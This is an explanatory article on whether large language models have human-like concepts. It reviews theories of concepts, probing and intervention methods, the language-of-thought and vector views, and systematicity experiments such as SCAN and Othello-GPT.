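# Do large language models have human-like concepts? Tests of format, flexibility and data efficiency

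## What a concept is, and what would show that a model has one

A concept is a mental representation that refers to something and that a thinker can combine with other concepts to form thoughts. Someone who thinks that birds fly uses a concept of birds and a concept of flying, and can use the same concept of birds to think that the cat has caught a bird. Writers on the subject put concepts in capitals (BIRD, CAUSE) to distinguish them from words and from the things themselves.

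Large language models are the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn to continue text by training on an enormous amount of it, and they write fluently about birds and causes. It is harder to establish whether anything inside them plays the role that the concept BIRD plays in a person. Psychologists have long faced the same difficulty with animals, infants and patients with brain injuries, and the tests they devised for those cases can also be used on machines. *How would we know if a machine "has concepts"?* (2026), a talk on applying such tests to machines, argues that current models succeed and fail in patterns unlike those of any naturally intelligent system.

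### A concept and the information stored with it

Psychologists often use "concept" to mean all the information a person draws on when categorizing and reasoning about something, such as birds. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science reserves "concept" for the mental representation and calls the stored information a conception. A person's conception of birds, as distinct from the concept BIRD, might include that most birds fly, that light bones help them fly, what a crow sounds like, and that a robin nested in the porch last spring. A person planning to hunt birds and a person planning to keep one as a pet draw on different parts of this information, though both may be using the same concept.

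The stored beliefs that make up a conception can be badly wrong. Someone who believes that arthritis affects the muscles has a false belief about arthritis, and could not have it without some way of thinking about arthritis. A language model's answers mostly reflect the conception, so a wrong answer about birds does not show that the model lacks the concept BIRD. Many correct answers would not show that it has the concept either, because they could come from memorized sentences with no connection between them. Sorting things correctly is also not enough to show that someone has a concept. English speakers hear a sharp boundary between the sounds /r/ and /l/, but a listener can do this without any representation of /r/ that they can use in thought.

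Many theorists also require free recombination. The best-known version of this requirement is the generality constraint, which the philosopher Gareth Evans formulated in 1982. Under this constraint, anyone who can think that a is F and that b is G can also think that a is G and that b is F. A child who can think that the dog is hungry and that the baby is asleep should be able to think that the dog is asleep and that the baby is hungry, even without believing either. If the child could not think the swapped thoughts, we would have reason to doubt that the original ones had parts at all, and "the dog is hungry" might be a single, undivided reaction to a whining dog. A language model can print all four sentences, but this proves little because all four may occur in its training text.

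*Concepts and Cognitive Science* (Laurence and Margolis, 1999) distinguishes two ways one concept can involve another, containment and inference. DROPPED THE ACCORDION contains ACCORDION, so nobody can think the first without the second occurring in the thought. RED may be related to COLOUR only by inference. A person could then think RED without COLOUR occurring, as long as they are disposed to infer that a red thing is coloured.

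### Four accounts of what people store

The oldest account of the stored information is that it is a definition. In Laurence and Margolis's example, BACHELOR breaks down into unmarried, male and adult, and anything that meets all three conditions is a bachelor. As Smith and Medin (1981) describe the view, a single summary of BIRD would cover the whole class, with no separate entries for robins, chickens or a pet canary. The account is attractive because the same list of conditions explains how people learn a concept (they assemble the conditions), how they apply it (they check the conditions) and what it refers to. But almost nobody can produce the definitions. Philosophers have not agreed on a definition of KNOWLEDGE since Edmund Gettier challenged the traditional one in 1963. People also classify borderline items inconsistently. The textbook chapter *Nature of Categories* describes an experiment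 in which people answered the same questions more than once, such as whether olives count as fruit or sponges as kitchen utensils. For borderline items, as many as 22 percent of their answers changed.

The psychologist Eleanor Rosch proposed in the 1970s that people store a prototype rather than a definition. A prototype is a set of properties that members typically have, and a thing counts as a member if it has enough of them. A penguin can therefore count as a bird even though it doesn't fly. The main evidence is that people treat some members as better examples than others. They judge apples to be more typical fruit than plums and are quicker to confirm that an apple is a fruit, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) recounts. Definitions allow for such differences but don't explain them. In 1975 Rosch and Mervis traced typicality to shared attributes. The items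 that people rated as typical had many attributes in common with other members of the category and few in common with members of rival categories. In made-up categories, such items were also easier to learn. In *Principles of Categorization*, Rosch explained that categories take this form because attributes occur in clusters. Wings, for example, go with feathers more often than with fur, so a category that follows such clusters provides a lot of information for little mental effort.

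According to the exemplar account, people remember particular members of a category, such as one metal spoon and one wooden spoon, and compare new things with them. In 1978, Douglas Medin and Marguerite Schaffer reported that people can find a less typical item easier to classify than a more typical one if it closely resembles a member they have already seen. This supports the exemplar account, because the more typical item would be easier if people compared both with an average of the category.

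On the remaining account, people have small theories, meaning knowledge of what causes what and of what makes a thing the kind of thing it is. The leading example is a set of stories about animals whose appearance changes, which Frank Keil told to children in the 1980s. In the version given by the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, an animal born a skunk comes to look and behave like a cat, and children reliably say that it is still a skunk. However, children's answers can depend on their age. *Teleological essentialism across development*, by Rose, Jaramillo and colleagues, reports that when surgery made a raccoon look like a skunk, Keil's kindergarteners (average age 5.8) thought it was now a skunk, while fourth graders (9.9) thought it was still a raccoon. Kelemen and Carey (2007) report that adults, too, deny that an animal is a skunk if plastic surgery made it look and spray like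 one. Later experiments with adults have found this answer less common and more sensitive to how the experimenter words the question. Still, anyone who gives this answer is relying on something other than appearance.

### Several kinds of information, or no concepts

None of these accounts explains all the findings, and the same person seems to switch between kinds of information. When tree experts are asked how far a fact about one kind of tree carries over to others, they often reason from causes and pay little attention to typicality. People seem to rely more on theories when they think aloud, and more on remembered examples when a category is unfamiliar. So most researchers now accept that prototypes, exemplars and causal knowledge all have a role, even for a single subject such as birds, and have stopped asking which account is true.

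Edouard Machery, in *Précis of Doing without Concepts*, a 2010 summary of a book, drew a harsher conclusion from the same evidence. He thinks prototypes, exemplars and theories are not parts of one concept. Machery uses "concept" as psychologists do, for the knowledge about a thing that comes to mind by default in most kinds of higher thinking about it. Prototypes, exemplars and theories contain different information, serve different mental processes and are probably learned in different ways. They also sometimes appear to give conflicting judgments that the thinker regards as equally good, which Machery thinks parts of one concept should not do. For example, between 20 and 80 percent of participants, depending on the pair of sentences, accepted both members of pairs such as "In a sense, tomatoes are a fruit" and "In a sense, tomatoes are not a fruit".

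If that is right, concepts are not a natural kind, a class whose members share many scientifically important properties because of a common cause, as samples of water do. Machery proposes that psychology drop the word "concept" and speak of prototypes, exemplars and theories. The argument is about whether the term is useful in a science, though people often shorten it to "there are no concepts".

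The tomato result gives only limited support to Machery's conclusion. The phrase "in a sense" encourages people to look for two readings, and Machery allows that other explanations are possible. In *The theoretical indispensability of concepts*, a commentary on the précis, Weiskopf replied that the evidence favours pluralism, the view that there are several kinds of concept, and that much of Machery's own theory presupposes concepts as constituents of thoughts. Other critics object that a kind can be useful to psychology because its members do the same job, even if they do it in different ways. More importantly, Machery's argument is about bodies of information, so it doesn't rule out a single recombinable representation, BIRD, that gives access to a mixed store. Whether a language model has such a representation is therefore a separate question from what information goes with it, including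 whether the model organises categories around typical members as people do.

### How a language model processes text

A model first cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a list of numbers, called a vector, for each one. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers, each of which revises every token's vector based on the tokens that came before it. The vector for a given token at a given layer is that token's hidden state. "Bank" therefore starts with the same vector in "river bank" and "savings bank" but ends up with different hidden states.

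To predict what comes next, the model takes the final hidden state h of the last token and gives every token w in its vocabulary a probability:

$$P(w \mid \text{text so far}) = \frac{\exp(u_w \cdot h)}{\sum_v \exp(u_v \cdot h)}$$

Here u_w is a vector the model has learned for the token w, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The more closely h aligns with u_w, the more probable w is. To generate text, the model picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

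The model's weights, the numbers that govern all these steps, come mainly from pretraining, in which the model repeatedly predicts the next token in a vast collection of text. After each batch of predictions, the training procedure slightly adjusts the weights to reduce −log P(actual next token), a penalty that grows as the model assigns that token a lower probability. Developers usually train the model further before release, for instance to follow instructions.

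In in-context learning, a model picks up a pattern from its prompt without any change to its weights. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave a pretrained model a prompt containing sixty colour codes with their names, all from one part of the spectrum, and then asked it to name colours from another part. The right name was among the model's three likeliest answers 34 percent of the time, against 13 percent when the pairs were random. They then rotated the colour space, so that each code had a different name but the relations among the colours stayed the same, and the score was 36 percent. The accuracy is modest, but Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, points out that remembered pairs could hardly have helped in the rotated version, so the model must have represented to some extent how colours relate to one another. It learned those relations in pretraining, so learning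 from a few examples in a prompt also draws on an immense amount of earlier text.

### Behaviour, probes and interventions

Behaviour is the easiest evidence to collect. It shows what a model can do and over what range of cases, but leaves open how the model does it. Yetman imagines a driver, Maha, who must fetch her children from school by a route she has never taken. If she comes home with them, she may have had a map, tried every street, or turned right at each corner in a town where that happens to work. If she comes home without them, she may still have had a good map but been blocked by roadworks.

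Language models can also pass tests by using shortcuts. In 2019 Tom McCoy and colleagues showed that BERT, an early model, judged whether one sentence follows from another partly by checking whether the first contained all the words of the second. This shortcut worked well on the usual tests, but it fails on pairs like "the judge thanked the lawyer" and "the lawyer thanked the judge", and BERT failed a test full of such pairs. Tests like this can rule out only the shortcuts that the tester has thought of.

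A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a model's internal hidden states. In the simplest case, it computes a weighted sum of the numbers in a hidden state and checks whether the sum passes a threshold. If the probe does well on new text, the hidden states carry information about the property. In technical terms, knowing the state h reduces uncertainty about the property z, so H(z) − H(z | h) > 0, where H measures uncertainty.

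An accurate probe may not have found the property it was meant to detect. Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann tested probes that used the hidden states of the model LLaMA to distinguish true statements from false ones, with accuracies between 72 and 97 percent. When the same probes were applied to negated versions of the statements, accuracy fell sharply, in some cases to below chance. The probes had apparently detected something that only correlated with truth in the original set. A failed probe is also poor evidence that the information is absent, since a different probe might find it.

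A model does not necessarily use the information that a probe can read from it. A chemist could analyze a street map of Toronto to learn what ink was available at the factory that printed it, but nobody uses that information to get across the city. Researchers test whether a model uses a piece of information by editing the hidden state and checking whether the output changes as expected.

The standard demonstration uses Othello-GPT, a small network of the same general type as a language model. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained it on millions of transcripts of the board game Othello, which listed the moves but gave no rules or picture of the board. Its moves were legal 99.99 percent of the time. It still scored 99.98 percent after training on data that lacked a quarter of the game tree, so it was not simply repeating games it had seen. Li's team trained probes to tell black squares from white,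 and only nonlinear probes could recover the board from the network's hidden states. Neel Nanda and colleagues instead labeled the squares "mine" or "yours", relative to the player about to move, and a linear probe was enough. They then added a vector to the hidden states that flipped one square from "yours" to "mine", and the network's predicted moves changed to suit the altered board. This is strong evidence that the network uses the representation, because random damage would be unlikely to produce moves that fit the altered board.

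Interventions can also mislead. If an edit doesn't change the output, the network may still hold the same information elsewhere. If it does, the edit may have disturbed other information in the same hidden state, so experimenters have to check, for example, whether probes for other properties still work. Othello is also an easy case, because the true state of each of the 64 squares is known at every move and a probe can be scored against it. Nobody has a comparable set of correct answers for BIRD or CAUSE. Yetman argues that language models have representations in a demanding sense, but leaves open whether any of them are concepts.

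### Format, flexibility and data efficiency

Arguments over that last step concern three questions. One is whether the representation has the right format, or structure. This question comes from philosophical theories of mental representation. Concepts might be symbols in a language of thought, which combine by a syntax as words do. They might instead be points in a vector space that get their meaning from their relations to one another, or links to perception and memory. Each view leads to different predictions about the results of probes and interventions.

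Flexibility is a criterion about what a concept does, and it comes from both Evans's constraint and experimental psychology. Researchers who study animal minds ask whether a response carries over to new cases. Psychologists who study adults expect people to use the same knowledge of dogs to recognise a dog, draw conclusions about dogs and understand the word "dog". A model that has the concept DOG should be able to use it outside the kind of context in which the concept was formed.

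Data efficiency is a developmental question about how much experience a learner needs. It covers both how few examples a person needs to learn a new concept and how much language a child hears in total, compared with the amount of text used to pretrain a model.

A system can fail on one of these counts and pass on another. A hand-written program that manipulates symbols has the format the language of thought hypothesis requires, but it may be useless outside the one task it was written for. A model may need far more words than any child hears to acquire anything like the concept BIRD, but then use it as flexibly as the child does.

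## The view that concepts are symbols in a language of thought

In a 1975 book, the philosopher Jerry Fodor set out the hypothesis that people think in a "language of thought", made up of symbols combined by a syntax. On this view the same symbol, DOG, occurs in the thought that the dog is hungry and in the thought that the dog bit the postman. The symbols are physical states of the brain and do not belong to English or any other spoken language, so infants and animals may have them too.

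In the late 1980s, many psychologists hoped that neural networks, which are made of simple connected units, would replace symbols in theories of the mind. Fodor and Pylyshyn used the language of thought hypothesis to argue against this in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture* (1988). They claimed that such a network either fails to explain how people think or is only the hardware on which a symbol system runs. Language models are also neural networks, so the argument, if sound, applies to them.

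### Why symbols would explain how people think

Human thought seems to be productive, meaning that a person with a finite brain can think indefinitely many thoughts. Symbols would explain this, because rules that can be reapplied to their own results can build endless combinations from a small stock of parts. Critics doubted that human thought is unlimited, noting that people get lost in sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Fodor and Pylyshyn attributed this to limited memory, since people easily follow a long sentence about the dog that chased the cat that ate the rat.

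Fodor and Pylyshyn did not want their case to depend on this dispute, so they rested it on systematicity. Anyone who can understand "John loves the girl" can also understand "the girl loves John". A tourist with a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat but not that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat, whereas a native speaker who can say one can say the other. Fodor and Pylyshyn thought the same was true of thoughts, even in animals. They were willing to bet that an animal that can learn to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle can also learn to choose the one in which the triangle is larger. They treat systematicity as a fact about minds that needs an explanation, whereas Evans's generality constraint is a condition for having concepts at all.

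Symbols can explain why anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. If the first thought is an arrangement of the symbols JOHN, LOVES and THE GIRL, anyone who can think it already has all the parts of the second and a way to combine them. The parts must also keep their meaning from one thought to another. If "slower than" meant something different each time, we could not conclude from "turtles are slower than rabbits" and "rabbits are slower than Ferraris" that turtles are slower than Ferraris.

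Fodor and Pylyshyn illustrate what networks lack by comparing two machines that infer A from "A and B". The symbolic machine writes P whenever an expression of the form "P and Q" appears on its tape. The expression "A and B" contains A as a part, and the rule works for any expression of that form. The network has a node labelled "A and B" and another labelled "A", and activity in the first causes activity in the second. The labels are only for the reader. No part of the "A and B" node means A, and spreading the node over many units would not change that unless some of the units formed a part that meant A.

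An engineer could wire such a network to infer A from both "A and B" and "A and B and C", but could just as easily wire it to draw only one of these inferences, or to draw them only from premises it acquired on a particular day of the week. We don't find minds like that, and nothing about networks in general explains why. A network could be systematic by building symbols with parts and applying rules to them, as the circuits of an ordinary computer do. Fodor and Pylyshyn have no objection to this, but the network would then implement a language of thought rather than provide an alternative to one. The later paper *Systematicity redux* presents this choice as a dilemma for anyone who wants networks to replace symbols.

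The argument is about explanation, so a language model counts as an answer to it only if the way the model represents the two sentences about John and the girl explains why it can handle both.

### Six properties to look for

Maps are also complex representations made of reusable parts, so having this structure is not enough to identify a language of thought. Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum, in *The Best Game in Town*, a 2023 review of evidence from across psychology, therefore describe six properties of a language of thought. They suspect that none is strictly necessary, but claim that the properties tend to occur together, so finding some makes the others more likely. They were writing about people and animals, but each property suggests something to look for in a language model.

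Discrete constituents are parts of a representation that can be removed or changed separately. Deleting "square" from "That is a pink square object" leaves "pink" intact, whereas in a picture of a pink square the same patch shows both the colour and the shape. Human memory for objects is like the sentence, since people can forget whether a book was open or closed and still remember its colour. To test a language model for discrete constituents, an experimenter could edit its hidden states for "pink square" to change the colour and check whether the shape stays the same.

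Role-filler independence means that a role stays the same whoever fills it, and a filler stays the same in any role. For example, the agent role and the representation of John are the same in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John". If a model has this property, a probe that learns to find the agent in sentences about some people should also find it in sentences about others. An intervention that swaps the roles should reverse the model's answers about who loves whom. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that tensor products, which bind a role vector to a filler vector by multiplying them, do not achieve this independence because the original elements lose their identity.

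In predicate-argument structure, a predicate applies to an argument to make a claim that is true or false, as TALL applies to MARY in "Mary is tall". A representation with this structure must have separate parts for the predicate and the argument, unlike a single unit for "John smokes", which even a very simple network could have. The representation must also apply the predicate to the argument, which takes more than having both parts active at once. A model that reads that Mary met a tall man should represent MARY and TALL without concluding that Mary is tall.

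Logical operators such as NOT, AND, OR and IF work the same way whatever they apply to. Someone who thinks the keys are in the car or the kitchen, and learns that they are not in the car, concludes that they are in the kitchen. The same inference works for any other pair of possibilities. Researchers could look in a language model for a single representation of negation that reverses the model's answers on any subject when added to its hidden states.

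Quilty-Dunn and colleagues call information inferentially promiscuous if the thinker can reason with it automatically, without putting it into words. Someone who knows the shop is shut on Mondays drops a plan to buy milk there that day without reciting an argument. This is awkward to test in a language model, which takes in and produces text. The closest equivalent is to change how the model's hidden states represent a fact, then check whether its answers to other questions that depend on that fact also change when it writes out no reasoning first.

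The last property is abstract content. Unlike a picture of a bottle, a symbol for bottles need not specify a particular shape or colour. If a model has such a symbol, part of its internal representation should be the same whether it reads about a wine bottle, a baby's bottle or, in French, *une bouteille*.

Quilty-Dunn and colleagues find several of these properties together even in human vision. People can follow a moving object while its colour changes, and they sometimes misremember a feature of one object as belonging to another. Both findings suggest that the visual system stores objects and their features as separate parts. But in a reply to the review, *Is language-of-thought the best game in the town we live?*, Lupyan (2023) argues that discrete constituents, role-filler independence and logical operators all fit human thinking poorly. If Lupyan is right, lacking all three could make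 a model more human-like.

### Learning as a search over programs

A theory of concepts should also explain how people learn new ones. In the probabilistic version of the hypothesis, the learner starts with some primitive symbols and rules for combining them. A new concept is a small program built from these primitives, and to learn it is to search for the program that best explains the examples. The learner compares programs by Bayes' rule:

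$$P(h \mid d) \propto P(h)\,P(d \mid h)$$

Here h is a program and d is the set of examples. P(h) is the program's probability before any examples, which is higher for simpler programs. P(d | h) is the probability of the examples if the program is right, allowing for some noise.

Suppose that every extra symbol halves P(h) and that examples carry the right label 90 percent of the time. A learner trying to work out what "wudsy" means sees a blue object labeled wudsy and a red one labeled not wudsy. The programs BLUE (one symbol) and BLUE OR GREEN (three symbols) fit these examples equally well, so BLUE is four times as probable. Then the learner sees a green object labeled wudsy. This label is nine times as likely if BLUE OR GREEN is right, so that program is now 9/4, or 2.25, times as probable as BLUE.

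Two sets of primitives can express the same concepts but differ in which ones they make easy to learn. The operator NAND ("not both") is enough to define all the other connectives, but A OR B then becomes (A NAND A) NAND (B NAND B). A learner with only NAND should therefore find "or" hard. Researchers can use the concepts people find easy to infer which primitives they have.

The approach became the leading model of human rule learning partly because it combines the structure of symbols with degrees of confidence, which older symbolic models lacked. It can also learn from very few examples, sometimes only one, and it fits the data well. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues report that models with a full set of connectives and quantifiers were better at predicting how people learn artificial rules than models with NAND alone or models that compare new items with remembered ones. Researchers have since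 applied the approach to kinship, number, causality and geometry. Sablé-Meyer and colleagues asked French adults, French kindergarteners and Himba adults without formal schooling to find the odd shape out in a group. A model that described each shape by a list of geometric properties matched people better than several neural networks did.

This success has limits. People can learn the concept "the tallest object that is either blue or green", but it isn't much like BIRD, and a task made of logical rules suits a learner that uses such rules. A good match with people's answers is also only indirect evidence that their minds contain such programs. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues accept that newer kinds of network may match people equally well.

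### Training networks to be systematic

Fodor and Pylyshyn mostly relied on thought experiments. *Generalization without Systematicity* (Lake and Baroni, 2017) tested real networks on SCAN, an artificial task in which the network turns commands into actions. The command "jump opposite left and walk thrice" means turn left twice, jump, and walk three times. The language has 13 words and 20,910 possible commands. The paper used recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and were then the standard design for machine translation.

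After training on a random 80 percent of the commands, the best network got 99.8 percent of the others right. Training on only 4 percent of the commands still gave about 93 percent accuracy. But the networks did much worse when the test differed systematically from the training. When networks trained on commands that needed up to 22 actions were tested on commands that needed 24 to 48, the best averaged 20.8 percent. In the test closest to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument, the networks were trained on "jump" only by itself, but on other verbs in every kind of command. Anyone who knows "walk twice" and "jump" can work out "jump twice", but the networks did very badly on such commands.

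*Jump to better conclusions* (2018) responded that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation. *Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributed the failure to real biases in the training data, where "jump" never appeared with another word. A follow-up study, described in *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), instead tested new arrangements of familiar words, such as "jump around right". It found considerably more evidence of systematic generalisation, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally.

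Lake and Baroni (2023), in *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, then tried to train a network to be systematic. They first gave 25 people a puzzle in an invented language where each instruction stood for a row of coloured circles. Some words named a colour, and others were functions, like "twice" in SCAN. After studying 14 examples, the participants got new instructions exactly right 80.7 percent of the time.

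The network was a transformer, the kind that language models use. Lake and Baroni trained it on a stream of similar puzzles, each with its own randomly generated grammar. Each input contained worked examples and a new instruction. Because the grammar kept changing, the network had to learn to work out what the words meant from the examples instead of memorizing their meanings. Its weights stayed fixed during the test. In the most systematic run, its most probable answers to the puzzle that people had solved were all correct. When it sampled answers according to their probabilities instead, it was right 82.4 percent of the time. This is close to the human score, which is not surprising because Lake and Baroni had mixed human-like errors into the training answers at about the human rate.

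A variant of the method reduced the error rate on SCAN tests of new words, including the "jump" test, to below 1 percent. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports a related result, in which a network trained on many tasks handled combinations of colours and animals that were not among its examples.

The obvious objection is that the training built the answer in. Fodor and Pylyshyn had already considered a theorist who decides to build only networks that can represent both "John loves the girl" and "The girl loves John". They replied that the theorist must also identify a mechanism that makes minds systematic. In the 2023 experiment, a symbolic grammar generated every puzzle. For SCAN, Lake and Baroni repeatedly swapped the meanings of words of the same type, which in effect taught the network that "jump" belongs with "walk". A symbolic model with the correct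 grammar and typical human errors built in also predicted people's answers to the puzzle about as well as the network did.

The rejoinder works as a point about explanation, since children don't practise on thousands of random grammars, and Lake and Baroni say they are modelling adult skill, not how people acquire it. But anyone who makes it accepts that an ordinary network, with no symbolic machinery added, can behave systematically. The network may have learned to implement symbols, but we can't tell from its answers alone. The rejoinder is also harder to apply to language models, because nobody designed their pretraining text to teach systematicity, although the people who wrote it presumably think systematically.

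### Inference or association in language models

Gottlieb, Kemp and Trager (2026), in *How LLMs Might Think*, ask what sort of thinking language models do, if they think at all. They distinguish inference, as when someone concludes from last night's rain that the ground is wet, from association, as when the thought of Paris brings France to mind. On Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's account, a step from one thought to another is an inference only if both thoughts have a sentence-like structure and a built-in rule responds to that structure. A model without language-like representations could not infer anything in this sense.

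Gottlieb and colleagues cite evidence that models have no sentence-like representations. A 2023 study suggests that transformers do not use variable binding, the assignment of particular values to general slots, and a 2024 study found that language models have limited systematicity. The philosopher Klein argues that models represent structure but probably don't use structured representations, much as a catalogue number can stand for a painting in three panels without having three parts itself. The two studies are weak evidence about current models because they could only test older ones. Finding sentence-like representations would not settle the question either, because one such thought could still lead to another by association, without its structure playing any part.

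Gottlieb and colleagues base their argument on how people can change a model's behaviour. Someone who vomits after eating lutefisk, a Nordic fish dish, will go on feeling sick at the smell even after learning that the fish was poisoned. Reasons don't break an association like this, but repeated exposure without the bad result (extinction) does, as does pairing with an opposite reward or punishment (counterconditioning). Gottlieb and colleagues classify further pretraining as extinction and training on human ratings as counterconditioning. They argue that a model cannot come to believe what a user tells it in a chat, or act on it as a reason, even though telling it something looks more like giving it a reason than training does. They hold that any beliefs a model has are stored in its weights, which stay the same during a chat.

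That step is open to doubt because Gottlieb and colleagues themselves count passing judgements as thoughts, alongside lasting beliefs, and a model could hold a passing judgement in its hidden states. They also grant that learning a pattern from a prompt doesn't look much like associative learning, especially if the model is using rules.

If they are right, language models may still think, but their minds are purely associative. In such a model, UNSCRUPULOUS might activate LAWYER without the model thinking that lawyers are unscrupulous. The model could have representations that refer to things and activate one another, but it would not combine them to reason, which is most of what concepts are for on the language of thought view.

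### Predictions for language models

If concepts are symbols, a model that has them should contain parts that recur unchanged from one thought to another, and the arrangement of these parts should determine what the model does next. Replacing one part should change all the conclusions that depend on it and leave the others unchanged. A probe that can tell who bit whom from the model's activations is not enough to show this. The parts need not be single units, because a network can implement a symbol as a pattern across many units.

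The view also predicts that concepts can be flexibly recombined. A model that can think that the dog bit the man should be able to think that the man bit the dog, however rarely its training text mentions such a thing. It may make more mistakes as thoughts become longer and more complex, but it should not fail just because a combination is unfamiliar. Such failures would suggest that the model has learned something more like a set of fixed phrases than concepts it can recombine.

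On this view, a learner that already has the right primitives should be data-efficient, needing only a few examples to learn a new rule. A learner without them should need to see many more of the combinations, and Lake and Baroni suggested in their first SCAN paper that this might be part of the reason neural networks need so much training data. The hypothesis leaves open how much experience it takes to acquire the primitives. A model could need an enormous amount of text to develop them in pretraining and then learn new concepts from a prompt as quickly as a person does.

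## The view that concepts are vectors defined by their relations

The numbers in a vector can serve as the coordinates of a point. Some cognitive scientists think that a concept such as BIRD is a point of this kind, in a space with thousands or even millions of dimensions. It is the concept BIRD because of where it lies among the other points and what the mind does with it. Piantadosi, Muller and colleagues (2024) make a broad case for this view in *Why concepts are (probably) vectors*. They argue that vectors could, at least in principle, do everything people need concepts for, including what Fodor and Pylyshyn thought only symbols could do, though they don't think any existing model captures the full range of human concepts. They are writing about people, but the view suits language models well because the models' hidden states are vectors.

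### From similarity to made-up categories

Similarity is the easiest relation to represent with vectors. The psychologist Roger Shepard pioneered multidimensional scaling, a method that places items in a space so that the distances between them match people's judgments of how alike they are. The method can recover the colour wheel from similarity ratings of pairs of colours alone. A single colour's coordinates mean nothing by themselves, because rotating the whole wheel would change all the coordinates without changing any distance. But the distances predict how readily people extend what they know about one item to another.

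Distance between vectors could also explain typicality. People are quicker to agree that a robin is a bird than that a goose is, and the reason may be that the vector for robins is closer to the vector for BIRD. The same kind of space can represent a prototype as a single point and a set of remembered exemplars as a cloud of points. Word2vec and GloVe, two programs from the 2010s, learned one vector per word from text, and people tend to rate words with closer vectors as more similar.

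A relation could be a step from one point to another. To complete "car is to cars as apple is to what?", start at "apple" and take the step that leads from "car" to "cars":

$$x = \text{apple} + (\text{cars} - \text{car})$$

Suppose we want to find x in the analogy "car is to cars as apple is to x". If "car" is (2, 1), "cars" is (2, 4) and "apple" is (7, 1), then x is (7, 4), and the answer is the word nearest that point. The method is less reliable than its famous examples suggest. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) reports that GloVe got 75 percent of the analogies right on one test but under 30 percent on a larger one. Piantadosi and colleagues accept that other ways of comparing vectors fit human analogies better, but think the general point still holds.

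Theories are harder to represent in a vector space. Whether a crowd is a parade depends on how many people there are, why they are there and how they are walking, though a crowd of commuters might look much the same. Recognising a parade therefore requires a network of facts and rules as well as a measure of resemblance. Piantadosi and colleagues reply that vectors can encode logical formulas and graphs, which most models of such theories use. This part of their case relies more on constructions that show what vectors could encode than on findings from trained networks.

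People also make up categories on the spot, such as things to take from the house in a fire, and these too have better and worse examples. A language model can turn the whole phrase into a vector and use it in the same way as the vector for a single word. When Piantadosi and colleagues asked models what to give someone who has just published a book, the suggestions included a personalized pen and artwork of the book's cover. They call this informal experimentation, and it is weak evidence that the models made up a category, because lists of gift ideas are common online.

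The proposal's central claim is that one stored vector serves all these purposes. The mind passes the vector for DOG through one function to judge similarity, another to list features and another to produce a definition. Each function can bring out different aspects of the vector. For example, dogs might be judged similar to goldfish when people are thinking about pets, but similar to wolves when they are thinking about animals that bite. Learning adjusts the stored vector until it works well for every task.

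### How a role could give a vector its meaning

None of this explains why a particular point should mean DOG. According to conceptual role semantics, a representation gets its meaning from its relations to other representations and the part it plays in reasoning. Piantadosi and colleagues illustrate this with fractions. Most computer processors can handle integers but have no built-in fractions, so a programmer might store the fraction a/b as the pair (a, b) and add these rules:

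$$(a,b) + (c,d) = (ad + cb,\; bd) \qquad (a,b) \times (c,d) = (ac,\; bd)$$

To add 1/2 and 1/3, the computer works out (1, 2) + (1, 3) = (3 + 2, 6) = (5, 6), which stands for 5/6. The first number in each pair is the numerator only because the rules treat it as one. The programmer could just as well have put the denominator first and changed the addition rule to match, so that (2, 1) + (3, 1) = (6, 5).

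The rule for multiplying fractions stays the same if the numerator and denominator are swapped. If a machine could only multiply fractions, nothing in how it worked would determine which number was the numerator. To define a concept, its role therefore has to be rich enough to rule out other interpretations.

Logicians call it Church encoding when the states of one system interact in a way that mirrors another system. Some very simple systems can carry out any computation this way, which is why Piantadosi and colleagues are confident that vectors can capture logic, programs and theories.

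Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, had already applied the idea to language models. They were answering Emily Bender and Alexander Koller. In 2020, Bender and Koller imagined an octopus that taps an underwater cable and learns to imitate the messages passing between two people. It uses "coconut" correctly but could not pick out a coconut. They concluded that a system trained only on text cannot learn meanings, because it never encounters the things words refer to.

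Piantadosi and Hill object that this assumes meaning depends on reference. People can think about an accordion the size of an aphid, or a perpetual motion machine, though neither exists. "The morning star" and "the evening star" both refer to Venus, but people once used the terms without knowing that both named the same object. Nobody learns what a postage stamp is by surveying all possible stamps, which might include glass ones, microscopic ones, or scents left by intelligent ants. Roughly, a stamp is something you pay for and attach to a letter so that someone will deliver it. The concept is tied to PAYMENT, LETTER and DELIVERY, so once credit cards existed, people knew without being told that they could use them to buy stamps.

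A model could learn such roles from text because people's concepts shaped what they wrote. It would infer the concepts from the text, much as astronomers could infer gravity from the moon's movements. In probably the most striking evidence Piantadosi and Hill cite, researchers aligned the word vectors of two languages well enough to translate between them, without knowing in advance which words correspond. This is possible only if words have similar relations to one another in both languages. But both sets of vectors came from text, so the result doesn't show that either is connected to the world.

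Piantadosi and Hill treat reference as one optional part of a concept's role, and they do not claim that models have everything people mean by their words. The octopus lacks part of the role of COCONUT, just as people who had never heard of H₂O lacked part of the role of WATER but still meant something by "water".

### The linear representation hypothesis

If concepts are vectors, we need to know how a single hidden state can hold several at once. Most researchers who study the insides of language models assume some version of the linear representation hypothesis, according to which each concept has its own direction in the space and a hidden state is the sum of the vectors for the concepts present:

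$$h = e(c_1) + e(c_2) + \dots + e(c_n)$$

In an example from *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (McCoy, Soulos and colleagues, 2026), "dogs" is (2.0, −0.3), "jump" is (0.6, 1.8), and "dogs jump" is their sum, (2.6, 1.5). The hypothesis explains why simple tools often work. A linear probe measures how far a hidden state extends in a given direction, and adding a vector strengthens the concept it stands for. When researchers strengthened the direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model released in 2024, it began mentioning the bridge in its answers.

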